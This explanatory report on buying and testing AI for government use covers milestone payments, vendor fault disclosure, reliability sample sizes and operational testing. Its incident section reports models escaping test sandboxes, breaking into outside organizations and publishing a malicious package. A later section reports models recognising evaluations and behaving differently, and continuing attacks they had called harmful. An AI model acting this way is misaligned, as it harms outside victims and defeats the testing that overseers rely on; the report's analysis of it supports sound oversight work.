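An AI vendor could ask for similar adjustments. The maker of a damage map might want to exclude cloudy or late photographs and cases where an analyst overruled the software. Each request could be fair, but together they might exclude most cases from a real storm. The contract should list the permitted exclusions and cap the share of cases they can remove.

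### What Maven's officials changed

Project Maven's early contracts were too vague for officials to hold vendors accountable. GAO reports that officials now add measures of model performance before awarding follow-on contracts and write more specific terms on data ownership.

Maven's officials also used small trial contracts, which let the buyer compare several systems and find some faults without the vendors' help. These trials don't make a vendor candid if a large order depends on the result. When the buyer finds a fault, written performance measures give it grounds to withhold a payment or demand a repair. GAO learned of these changes from Maven's officials and gives no error rates from before and after, so it's unclear whether vendors now report more faults.

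### A schedule for a $50 million purchase

The schedule below applies these lessons to a hypothetical purchase of storm-damage software. The final column shows how much the agency will have paid if it withdraws at each step instead of making that step's payment.

| Step | Payment | Evidence that releases it | Who judges | Paid if the agency leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | $4 million | A working trial version, the vendor's test results and its list of known failures | Contracting officer, with a technical adviser | $0 |
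| Independent test | $8 million | On withheld photographs, the software misses at most 5 percent of damaged buildings of each type | A test team outside the program office | $4 million |
| Operational test | $10 million | The agency's analysts finish a realistic storm exercise in 72 hours, within the same error limit | The test team | $12 million |
| First region, six months | $8 million | Inspectors recheck a random sample of buildings and confirm the limit | The test team | $22 million |
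| Full deployment, one year | $12 million, in four equal parts | Quarterly rechecks stay within the limit, and every new version passes the withheld test | The test team | $30 million, plus any quarters already paid |
| Held back until the end of that year | $8 million | A full year within the limit, and no known fault left unreported | The test team, with an outside expert for disputes | $42 million |

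Every step after set-up is an option that the agency can let lapse without a fee. The agency also keeps its old inspection teams until full deployment, because it would have little use for an exit clause if it could no longer do the work itself. More than half the money, $28 million, remains unpaid until after the operational test. This follows the practice of the leading companies that GAO studied, which save their largest investments for a validated design.

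A vendor that reports a fault before a test gets 60 days to repair it and a free test afterward. If the agency still decides to stop, the vendor gets $1 million toward its closing costs. A vendor that fails because of a fault it hadn't reported gets nothing for that step and pays for any second test. The payments follow Levitt and Snyder's order, highest for success and lowest for an unannounced failure.

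### Moving one payment from a date to a test

The $8 million payment for the independent test shows how much the trigger matters. Suppose the vendor knows about the mobile-home fault, and repairing it would cost $2 million and take longer than the time left. If the vendor reports the fault, it pays for the repair, and there is a 10 percent chance that the agency will leave anyway. The vendor can then expect to net 0.9 × 8 − 2 = $5.2 million.

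If the payment simply came due on June 1 and nobody else was likely to find the fault by then, hiding it would be worth the full $8 million.

Now suppose the payment depends on an independent test with an 80 percent chance of finding the fault. If the test finds it, the vendor must pay for the repair, and the agency still leaves half the time. Hiding the fault is then worth 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 8 − 2) = $3.2 million to the vendor.

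| Terms of the $8 million payment | Reporting | Hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Due on a date | $5.2 million | $8 million |
| Due on passing the independent test | $5.2 million | $3.2 million |
| Same test, but a 40 percent chance that the agency leaves after a report | $2.8 million | $3.2 million |

With the independent test, reporting is the vendor's better choice if the test has more than about a 47 percent chance of finding the fault, but only if the agency usually continues the contract after a report. In the last row, the test is just as likely to find the fault, but the vendor hides it because the agency is too ready to end the contract.

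The test also gives the vendor a reason to look for faults. If its engineers think there is a 50% chance that their software misses mobile homes, a check that would settle the question is worth up to $1 million to the vendor, compared with nothing under the dated payment.

With more time, the vendor could repair the fault without reporting it and end up with $6 million. The agency would get better software but wouldn't learn where it had been weak, or that the repair might be incomplete. Extra time is therefore useful to offer in return for a report.

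### A duty to list known failures

Lockheed has to ask permission to deliver an F-35 that doesn't fully meet the contract, and these requests amount to a list of known faults. GAO found that by March 2025 the list contained 830 separate faults, of which 475 were still open, some after 15 years. Since the tenth batch, aircraft have arrived with an average of about 40 faults each.

This is good evidence that a vendor will list faults when doing so lets it deliver and get paid, but poor evidence that the list leads to repairs. The program's database didn't record how risky each fault was, what a repair would cost or when it would happen. Officials said most faults were low-risk but could not supply data to support this. In June 2025 the program asked for over $283 million to correct some of the faults, so the government was paying for at least some repairs itself.

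A duty to list failures can also discourage a vendor from looking for them, as Matthews and Postlewaite argued. An independent test reduces that problem, because the vendor can lose payment over failures it didn't look for. The list should go to both the test team and the program manager, and each entry should have a risk rating, a repair date and a named person responsible for it.

### Repairs and warranties

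Making the vendor pay for repairs seems fair and encourages careful work, but it also makes reporting faults more expensive for the vendor. In the example above, the vendor would earn $2 million more by reporting if the agency paid for the repair. As a compromise, the vendor could pay for faults that breach the contract, and the agency could share the cost of other faults that the vendor reports promptly.

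In the 1980s, Congress required warranties on most major weapons. GAO's *Weapons Acquisition* (1996) estimated that the military was spending about $271 million a year on them and getting back about 5 cents for every dollar. Officials filed few claims. On eight contracts with full records, the price of the warranties exceeded the claims by $89 million, which the contractors kept. Most procurement officials GAO interviewed did not believe the warranties improved quality, because contractors estimated how often their products would fail and included the cost of repairs in the price.

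GAO also questioned the basic idea. An insurer spreads a risk over many customers, but the government is often a weapon's only buyer, so it pays for the entire expected loss. This is less of a problem with a general-purpose chatbot, because the vendor can repair a fault once for thousands of customers.

The only real benefit GAO found was extra time after acceptance for the military to show that a product didn't meet the contract and demand a repair. This extra time is more useful for AI, because its accuracy may fall after acceptance.

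Those warranties covered only what the contract specified, as did the Sergeant York's. A warranty on results in use would cover more faults, but it would also cause more arguments about who was to blame, like those over the F-35's readiness rate. The $8 million held back in the schedule has a practical advantage over either kind of warranty, because the agency keeps the money unless the vendor shows that the system works. To benefit from a warranty, the agency has to notice a fault and file a claim.

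### False claims and whistleblowers

Nira Schwartz sued TRW under the False Claims Act over its missile-defense software. Under the Act, a company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. A whistleblower who brings a successful case generally receives 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. The Act also bars employers from firing people for reporting false claims, and a court can order reinstatement and double back pay.

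The Act applies only if the vendor submitted something false or misleading. A vendor that is paid on set dates, under a contract that never mentions mobile homes, has probably made no false claim by staying silent about them. If the vendor has to certify a list of known failures with every invoice, leaving out the mobile homes carries much greater legal risk. The certified list also gives an engineer who knows about the omission a document to point to.

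The Act only modestly rewards prompt confession. A court can reduce the damages multiple from three to no less than two if a company reports everything it knows within 30 days of learning of the violation, cooperates fully and comes forward before any legal action begins. If the agency lost the whole $8 million payment, the company would owe at least $16 million after confessing, or $24 million if it stayed silent and was caught. Ignoring other penalties, confessing has the lower expected cost only if the company puts its chance of being caught above two thirds.

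Reporting the fault before sending the invoice protects a vendor much better. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court treated full payment by a government that knew of a violation as very strong evidence that the requirement was not material. So a vendor that told the agency about a fault and was paid anyway is hard to sue over it. This gives vendors a reason to report. But a vendor might try to get the same protection by telling only a friendly program manager, so the contract should say who must receive the report.

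Schwartz's case is mixed evidence that the Act brings faults to light. Outside pressure probably helped produce the companies' fullest written account of the flight test, but Schwartz had lost the job at TRW and had to sue without the Justice Department's help. An engineer judging by this case alone might well stay quiet.

Legal pressure has some theoretical support. In *No news is good news*, Marinovic and Varas (2016) model companies that risk lawsuits for withholding bad news from investors, and conclude that stricter law may be an efficient way to get information to the market. In their model, the threat of lawsuits also makes companies disclose less good news. Unlike most investors, an agency can write its own tests into the contract, so it doesn't have to rely on lawsuits.

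### When a company reports its own incidents

AI companies sometimes publish faults voluntarily. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. Two days later Anthropic began checking its own records, and on July 30 it published its findings in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

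Claude models broke into the real systems of outside organizations during three sets of security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. One model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. Anthropic notified the organizations on July 27, and the two it could reach had not noticed the break-ins.

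The July report was prompt but too favorable to the company. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and noted that the newest of the three models had stopped when it realized its target was real. Anthropic revised both points in September 2026 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Anthropic also reran the newest model from points in the record and found that it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

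Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It found the incident in August while assembling records to share with METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious. The company admitted that its audits before release had not led it to expect misbehavior this severe, and promised to publish such findings regularly, with clear criteria for what it reports and when.

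Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asks whether the July report was really marketing, and quotes one of the firm's analysts joking that Anthropic was boasting about its models. A company might well want to look both powerful and honest, but that motive seems less plausible for the September assessment, which withdrew the most flattering parts of the first report. The victims needed to be told, whatever the company's motive.

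Anthropic looked for incidents only after a competitor had disclosed a similar problem, and by then the oldest was six months old. A buyer can't count on another company's disclosure to prompt a search next time. The two reports suggest that contracts should require the vendor to notify the agency within a few days of finding a serious incident, and should not penalize an honest first account that the vendor later corrects. If contracts penalize corrections, companies will either wait to report until they are certain or defend their first version.

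### Outside testers and new versions

The fourth incident is good evidence for giving outsiders access, because Anthropic found it while preparing for an outside review. Outside testers can also report faults themselves. Five days after Anthropic's July report, the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident from its own tests of Claude, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

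The terms on which reviewers get access affect what they can publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their work for METR, though it redacted nothing. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's reviewers found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR was free to disclose these redactions and to disagree with the company. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought they might already have crossed a threshold that the company had set as an early warning.

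A government buyer should ask for better terms than METR got. The agency's testers can sign confidentiality agreements and see everything, and the vendor should have no veto over what they tell the agency.

Testers also need to know when the model changes. When Anthropic recreated part of the malicious-package incident as a simulation, the original model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Test results for the original model would have been badly wrong for the newer ones, and vice versa. A contract can require 30 days' notice of a new version and let the agency keep the old one running until the new one passes the withheld test. GAO reports that the General Services Administration already retests models over time, partly to judge whether new versions justify their often much higher prices.

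### Will good vendors refuse these terms?

Companies with plenty of private customers can decline government work, and some already avoid contracts that require a special accounting system. Vendors that stay may charge for the extra risk, as the weapons makers did for their warranties. A buyer locked in to one vendor may not get the terms at all.

The objection is strongest against terms that cost a good vendor as much as a bad one, such as paperwork and unlimited liability. It is weaker against payments that depend on results, because these are worth more to a good vendor. If the agency holds back $8 million, a vendor with a 95 percent chance of earning it can expect $7.6 million, while a vendor with a 40 percent chance can expect only $3.2 million. The weaker vendor therefore has more reason not to bid, as the agency wants.

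Even a good vendor has to wait for the money, though. At an interest rate of 10 percent, going without $8 million for two years costs about $1.6 million, which a large company can absorb more easily than a start-up. The agency could pay interest when it releases the money, or make the set-up payment larger.

Good vendors may also fear failing a test through bad luck. If a test wrongly fails 10 percent of good systems, allowing a second independent test reduces that to 1 percent. But if each test passes 20 percent of bad systems, allowing two tests lets 36 percent of them through. The schedule therefore includes a free second test only for a fault that the vendor reported in advance and then repaired.

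The full schedule would be excessive for a small purchase. An agency buying a $200,000 writing assistant could subscribe for three months, check a random sample of its output and renew only if the error rate was acceptable. The vendor would still have to report known faults and give notice of new versions, which should cost an honest company little.

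## How much testing does it take to show that an AI system is reliable?

In the payment schedule for storm-damage software, the vendor earns $8 million if the software misses at most 5 percent of the damaged buildings of each type. Suppose the test team tries it on photographs of ten damaged mobile homes, and it marks all ten as damaged. This is weak evidence, because software that misses 10 percent of damaged mobile homes, twice the allowed rate, would also get all ten right about 35 percent of the time. A short formula gives the number of homes needed to make such a lucky result unlikely.

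### A test that allows no failures

Suppose a system handles each case correctly with probability *R*, its reliability, and that one result has no bearing on the next. It then gets through *n* trials without a failure with probability *R*ⁿ. The buyer chooses a confidence level *C*, such as 95 percent, and makes the test long enough that a system no better than *R* passes at most 1 − *C* of the time. Setting *R*ⁿ equal to 1 − *C* and taking logarithms gives:

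*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

To show 95 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence, the team needs to test the software on 59 wrecked mobile homes (ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4, rounded up), and the software has to find all of them.

| Reliability to show | Trials at 90% confidence | Trials at 95% confidence | Trials at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 99% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
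| 99.9% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

At 95 percent confidence, the number of trials needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate the buyer will accept, so cutting that rate to a tenth makes the test ten times as long. The documentation for the Python package `reliability` includes a worked example for 99.9 percent reliability at that confidence, with a warning that any failure voids the claim.

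The acceptable error rate depends on how often the agency will use the system. After Hurricane Ian, FEMA's model passed more than 920,000 structures as undamaged. If inspectors had visited 299 of them at random and found no damage, FEMA could have been 95 percent confident that the model was wrong about fewer than 1 percent of them. That still allows for up to about 9,200 damaged structures. If inspectors had visited 2,995 and again found no damage, the limit would have fallen to about 920. This would have been a small job compared with analysts' review of 77,000 structures.

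### Why good vendors resist it

A test that allows no failures can reject good products. Suppose the contract requires 99 percent reliability and the vendor's software is 99.5 percent reliable, so it fails half as often as the contract permits. Its chance of passing 299 trials without a failure is 0.995²⁹⁹, or about 22 percent, so the producer's risk, the chance that a good system fails the test, is about 78 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of passing, the software could fail only about once in 2,800 uses.

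Even an honest vendor can object to such a test. The usual compromise is a longer test that allows some failures. In each row below, software that is only 99 percent reliable has at most a 5 percent chance of passing, so the buyer's protection stays the same.

| Failures allowed | Trials | Chance that 99.5% reliable software passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% |
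| 10 | 1,693 | 77% |
| 17 | 2,550 | 90% |

The longest test takes more than eight times as many trials as the shortest. If each trial takes $500 of an inspector's time, the cost rises from about $150,000 to $1.3 million. That may still be worth paying on a $50 million purchase, where a 78 percent chance of rejecting a good product is expensive for both sides. A buyer might accept 17 misjudged sheds but no missed hospitals, so the allowance should not cover every kind of failure.

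SaRS's *Reliability Demonstration Plans*, a chapter of a British reliability manual, points out that only an infinitely long test could eliminate both the risk of accepting an unreliable system and the risk of rejecting a reliable one. But the test can be short when the buyer only needs to distinguish systems whose reliability differs greatly. *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk* (2013), from STAT T&E COE, a US military center for test statistics, gives a plan that distinguishes 90 percent reliability from 80 percent in 86 trials, allowing up to 12 failures, with a 10 percent risk of each error.

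Earlier evidence can also shorten a test. DOT&E's *Reliability Test Planning Guidance 3.0*, written for the Defense Department's operational testers, gives an example for a vehicle. A classical test that allows one failure takes 7,780 miles of driving and carries a 58 percent producer's risk, which is the chance that a sufficiently reliable vehicle fails the test. A Bayesian test, which also uses what testers already know about the vehicle, takes 2,940 miles and cuts that risk to 5 percent. The buyer's risk of accepting an unreliable vehicle is 10 percent in both tests. For an AI system, the shorter test could give the buyer false confidence if the vendor chose the earlier results or if they came from a previous version of the model.

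### How a test affects who bids

A vendor that knows its product is bad will weigh the cost of bidding against its chance of passing the test. *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) applies this idea to a regulator that approves new products without knowing which are good. The regulator can deter companies with bad products by setting their chance of passing equal to the cost of the trial divided by the company's benefit from approval. For an average late-stage drug trial, Tetenov puts this level at around 15 percent, which is much more lenient than the customary 5 percent because such trials are expensive.

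A large AI contract probably calls for a stricter test. Suppose that bidding costs $2 million, including the test, and winning earns $100 million. A vendor that knows its system falls short but has a 5 percent chance of passing still has reason to bid, because its expected profit is 0.05 × $100 million − $2 million = $3 million. Bidding loses money on average only if the chance of passing is below 2 percent. If the contract requires 99 percent reliability and the test allows no failures, reducing the chance from 5 percent to 2 percent raises the number of trials from 299 to 390.

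The ordinary 299-trial test still deters vendors of the worst systems. Software that is 98 percent reliable passes only about 0.2 percent of the time, so its vendor would lose nearly $2 million on average. A vendor whose software is less than 99 percent reliable can expect to profit from taking the test only if the software is at least about 98.7 percent reliable, and a buyer that mistakenly accepts such software is not much worse off.

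*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) shows that how strict a test needs to be depends on how much a company gains by passing it. In the paper's example, a drug trial costs $10 million and passes 5 percent of useless drugs and 80 percent of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug loses $5 million on average by running the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it gains $40 million on average, so companies have reason to test useless drugs. If they test 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56 percent of approved drugs will be useless, even though the test is the same. Lowering the pass rate for useless drugs to 0.5 percent would make testing them unprofitable again.

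The chance that a system that passes a test is reliable depends on how many unreliable systems enter, and a large award attracts more of them. Passing a test at 95 percent confidence therefore doesn't mean a system has a 95 percent chance of being reliable.

The filter deters only vendors that know their product is bad, and a company that has avoided measuring its failure rate may still bid in good faith. The filter can also deter good vendors when the contract is worth little. If winning earns only $5 million, a vendor with 99.5 percent reliable software and a 22 percent chance of passing loses $0.9 million on average by bidding. With the 2,550-trial test, the same vendor would gain $2.5 million on average if the agency paid for the extra trials. Start-ups may stay away even when they would gain on average, because they can't afford to lose the $2 million. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing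 with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) extends the theory to such bidders.

Testing may continue after the award, so a vendor can ask to stop counting when the results look good. In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026) design contracts that remain safe for the buyer no matter when the vendor stops. The buyer keeps a running evidence score that begins at 1. Under one rule for a 99 percent requirement, each success multiplies the score by about 1.009 and each failure divides it by 10. A system that doesn't meet the requirement has at most a 1 in 90 chance of reaching a score of 90, however long the test runs.

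The buyer can attach milestone payments to these scores. If the system is bad, a $10 million payment at a score of 10 costs the buyer at most $1 million on average, and so does a $90 million payment at a score of 90. These average costs add up to no more than the $2 million cost of bidding, so a vendor with a bad system can't expect a profit. A vendor whose system never fails earns the first payment after 255 trials and the second after 498. A single failure cancels the gain from about 254 successes.

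### What counts as a trial?

All these numbers assume that trials are independent, but test cases for AI often aren't. Suppose a test uses 299 photographs from ten neighborhoods, about 30 from each. Houses on one street tend to have similar roofs and appear in the same light, so if the software handles one house correctly, it will probably handle the neighboring house correctly.

Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of cases in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. With *m* = 30 and *ρ* = 0.2, the divisor is 6.8. The 299 photographs then count as about 44 independent ones, and a perfect score shows roughly 93 percent reliability instead of 99.

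If an agency wants to know whether the software will work in the next hurricane, the right unit may be larger still, because each hurricane is in a sense a single trial. The agency would need 59 hurricanes to show that the software works in 95 percent of hurricanes, which would take too long. Old photographs from many storms are a reasonable substitute if the vendor did not train the software on them, and the results should be reported separately for each storm.

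A test result also applies only to the kinds of case that the test included. Five types of building, three regions and two kinds of weather make 30 combinations, and showing 95 percent reliability in each takes 30 × 59 = 1,770 trials. An agency with less money could concentrate on the combinations where a failure would do the most harm, but it would have to acknowledge that it doesn't know the failure rate for the others.

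### One right answer is weak evidence

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so testers also have to decide how many times to ask each one. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

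The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the same five averaged 85.8 percent. Across all 18 models, the gap between the rate of succeeding at least once and the rate of succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

The success rate drops over a series of answers partly because the chances of error compound. A model that gets each answer right 97 percent of the time, independently, gets four in a row right about 89 percent of the time and 20 in a row about 54 percent. Agents' tasks take many steps, so a buyer should count a whole task as one trial. An agent can score high on single steps and still often fail the task.

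The exam included an original question only if at least one of five models answered it wrong at least once in four tries. These scores therefore reflect known weak spots and don't estimate how often the models fail in ordinary office work. They are still useful evidence for a buyer of image software, because visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped far less with visual perception than with text.

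### New versions and familiar tests

A vendor's update can invalidate an old test result. If an agency repeats a 299-trial test every month, it needs 3,588 trials a year. Running software on stored photographs is cheap, so most of the expense is in checking the answers. An agency can avoid much of that expense by running the old and new versions on the same photographs. If they disagree on only 40 out of 3,000, staff need to recheck only those 40. This works less well for chatbots, which can word the same answer in many ways.

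The agency also has to know when the model has changed. Chugg and colleagues cite work by Velasevic and colleagues on contracts to protect customers from a provider that secretly substitutes a weaker model. Repeated tests on fresh cases could detect an unannounced substitution.

Vendors can also tune their systems to a test that is reused. Software trained on the 299 test photographs could pass every time and still miss mobile homes elsewhere. The standard defense is to test systems on cases the vendor has never seen. Kelly and colleagues published only about a fifth of their questions, which limits such tuning whether or not that was the aim. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends that the Defense Department run its own tests before awarding contracts, using classified threats and unusual missions that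 outside vendors could not easily reproduce.

Keeping the test data secret is harder when an agency buys AI as a service. To test the model, the agency has to send its photographs to the vendor's computers, so they are no longer secret after the first run. The agency can run the model on government machines, replace the photographs after each test, or require the vendor to delete them. Replacing the photographs is the safest option, but it needs a steady supply of new cases with known answers.

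Vendors also need to learn enough from a failed test to repair the fault. The test team can describe the weakness, such as missed damage to mobile homes with metal roofs, and supply a few examples from outside the test. It should withhold the test photographs, because a vendor that receives every wrong answer can correct those cases one by one without improving the software much.

### Models that recognize a test

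A chatbot or an agent can sometimes detect that a task looks artificial, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If it then behaves more carefully than usual, the test underestimates how often it fails in normal use. Software that only classifies photographs doesn't have this problem, because it can't reason about why it is receiving them.

In a hypothetical example, a model makes serious errors in 0.5 percent of the cases it recognizes as tests and in 5 percent of all others. If it recognizes 80 percent of the test cases, the test shows an error rate of 1.4 percent, although the rate in real use is 5 percent. A longer test would only measure the 1.4 percent more precisely.

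Models are good at telling tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test records and real conversations. Given one of each, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rank the test as more test-like about 89 percent of the time, and the weakest 76 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. In each of the three commercial families in the study, the newest model did best. But the models were judging records of completed interactions, so the study doesn't show whether they use this ability during a task.

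Reading what a model writes is a poor way to find out whether it knows it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a comparison of two versions of Claude by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. When asked afterward, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent of tests as tests, and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent. The share of tests in which the model mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent. A buyer who looked only for spontaneous remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

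The institute's October 2026 report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), shows how this can spoil a comparison between versions. The researchers put eight models through 100 simulated security exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs, the later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 percent, and Opus 5.5 never did.

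This may be the huge improvement it appears to be. But the possibility of an alignment test, meaning a test of whether the model would respect its limits, came up in only 2 percent of Mythos 5's runs and far more often in those of the newer Anthropic models. Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently say whether the newer models behaved better or were just better at spotting the test.

A model that suspects it is in a simulation may also behave worse than usual, since it may conclude that nobody can get hurt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted the attack in 32 percent of runs, and in 89 percent it stated that its tool results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation. That seems right, because in the real incident that prompted their work, Mythos 5 had mistaken a real software maintainer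 for a simulated one.

The investigation also suggests that asking a model what it would do can't replace testing it on the task. When the researchers resumed the original task in a simulation, six of seven models often continued the attack in situations where, if asked directly, they said it would harm real people. A vendor's questionnaire about safe conduct that included the model's own answers would not have revealed this. The experiments covered only security exercises, so the percentages don't apply to other work.

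Test awareness seems to have kept rising in later models. Anthropic reported that it shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gave little indication of how much test awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. The size and direction of that change would be more useful to a buyer than the percentage of records affected. Testers could estimate both by running the same tasks with and without the clues that make the tasks look artificial.

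Models recognize tests more often in some settings than in others. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control robots, found almost no sign that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6 Astra suspected a test during hazardous tasks. Across all the models, 13 to 16 percent of 2,326 episodes showed such suspicion, depending on which of three methods was used to label the models' written reasoning. But the labels missed any suspicion the models did not write down, and a remark that the surroundings were simulated did not count by itself. These limits may partly explain why GPT-6 Astra's results differ so much between the two studies.

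### Trial use beside the old method

An agency can avoid several of these problems by running the new system alongside its existing practice. For three months, say, staff decide every case as usual while the system handles the same cases, without seeing its answers. Evaluators then compare the two sets of answers. The cases are new, so the vendor can't have tuned the system to them. They are also real, which gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested.

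Because staff decide every case, this method can reveal both false alarms and damaged buildings that the system missed. Staff make mistakes too, so evaluators should send disagreements to an inspector, along with a random sample of the cases where staff and the system agreed.

In a trial of this kind, an office that handles 20 cases a day would collect 1,200 in 60 working days. Even if the system made no errors and the cases were independent, the trial would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the system fails less than about once in 400 cases. Three months might also pass without a storm, which would leave no new storm damage cases to test. An agent that books appointments or changes records is even harder to test this way, because it can only propose actions while staff carry out their own. Evaluators then can't see how it responds to the results of its actions, including its mistakes.

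The agency also pays for the work twice during the comparison, so it may be tempted to stop comparing on launch day. It could instead have staff keep deciding one case in 20, chosen at random, by the old method. At 20 cases a day, that gives about 250 comparisons a year, enough to notice a large decline after an update. It also keeps a few people in practice at the old method.

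## What does independent operational testing add, and who does it now?

Testing a system alongside the method it would replace shows how often the system is wrong about ordinary cases, but not how soldiers would use it while an enemy tried to fool it. Militaries try to find that out by adding an opponent to an operational test. The test is independent if the evaluators don't answer to the officials who run the program.

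### Testing a system that finds targets

Suppose the Army wants software that picks out missile launchers in drone video. In a specification test, the software correctly classifies 95 percent of launchers and 95 percent of civilian trucks. The Army still needs to know whether the software would help a unit find launchers before they drive away.

Testers first choose a measure of mission success, such as the share of launchers the unit finds within an hour, and a limit on how many civilian trucks it may report as targets. They set the pass mark before the test, which the Army never did for soldiers' acceptance of its IVAS goggles. They also plan some trials without the software, because the software is worth buying only if it beats the analysts' existing methods.

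High accuracy does not guarantee mission success. In an invented example, the area contains 20 launchers and 2,000 trucks, and the software flags 119 objects, of which 19 are launchers and 100 are trucks. If two analysts have an hour and each needs five minutes per object, they can check 24 objects, and on average about four of those will be launchers. The software is 95 percent accurate, yet the unit finds only a fifth of the launchers in time. CNAS (2025), a think tank, warns more generally that technical measures may not match operational performance.

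The users should be ordinary analysts who have taken the standard training course, and no vendor engineer should sit beside them adjusting the settings. US law bars manufacturers from taking part in these tests, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by the watchdog group POGO.

The analysts work at night, in bad weather and with an unreliable data link, using the computers they would take into the field. The computers matter because developers often compress a model to fit smaller hardware, which can change how well the model works. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the Department of Defense's main guidance on operational testing of AI, tells testers to consider this effect.

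In an operational test, an opposing force tries to beat the software. It might hide launchers under nets, park them among trucks or build decoys, while specialists look for patterns that mislead the model when painted on a roof. Evaluators use trackers on every vehicle to establish what was really there. Afterward, they report how the unit using the software performed and in which conditions it failed.

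An exercise like this produces too few trials to measure rare errors, so testers also need a large set of withheld images. The exercise is better at revealing problems that nobody thought to put in the specification.

### What these tests find

Many weapons do badly in operational tests, although most have presumably already been tested against their specifications. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, judged 89 of 167 systems (53 percent) operationally effective in fiscal years 2016 to 2024, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026). It found 77 of 159 (48 percent) operationally suitable, which roughly means reliable and usable enough for service. Common problems included immature software, poor reliability and inadequate training.

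In fiscal 2025 only four of 11 systems were effective. This is weak evidence of a decline, because a result at least that bad would occur by chance about a fifth of the time at the old rate. It seems more worrying that in ten of the report's 28 system evaluations, the office could not fully judge the system because early fielding and early tests had not produced enough data.

One evaluation covered billing software in the military's electronic health record, part of the same system Veterans Affairs is installing. Medical staff could document care and assign billing codes. But front desk staff often failed to record details needed for billing, partly because their training hadn't prepared them for the extra work, and other employees had to correct the claims by hand. The evaluation therefore found the software "not operationally effective" for billing from start to finish. Testing each function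 separately could easily have missed these failures.

### A power to delay, not to forbid

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 in response to scandals that included the Sergeant York gun and the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam. The Senate voted 91 to 5 for it, according to a letter to Hegseth published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026). In 1986 Congress added live-fire testing, which shows how well weapons destroy targets and survive hits.

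The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reports to the defense secretary and Congress. The military services' own test organizations run most of the tests, while DOT&E approves the plans, observes the testing and writes a separate assessment.

A major program can't go beyond limited production, often a tenth of the planned total, until a report from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, has reached Congress. The defense secretary can then proceed even if the report is damning, and POGO gives the F-35 as an example. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* therefore overstates the office's power when it states that no weapon can enter full production without the office's "signoff."

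Still, a guaranteed report on a realistic test by outsiders gives a vendor less reason to hide a fault. The buyer is more likely to find the fault, and the program's managers can't suppress the result as easily as they could a private warning from the vendor. But the test has to come before the large order. If the Army has already bought most of the units, it can only use the report to decide what to repair.

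The law requires this oversight for programs above a cost threshold and for others that the secretary designates as major, and the director may add more. The office's formal mandate does not cover programs on the "middle tier of acquisition" pathway, a fast track for prototypes and quick fielding, so the office oversees them only if it chooses to.

Office AI tools can also receive little scrutiny. DOT&E's March 2026 report has chapters on dozens of programs, including the IVAS goggles, but none on GenAI.mil or Maven. Someone else may be testing them, but the public can't look up DOT&E's findings on either the way it could for a missile.

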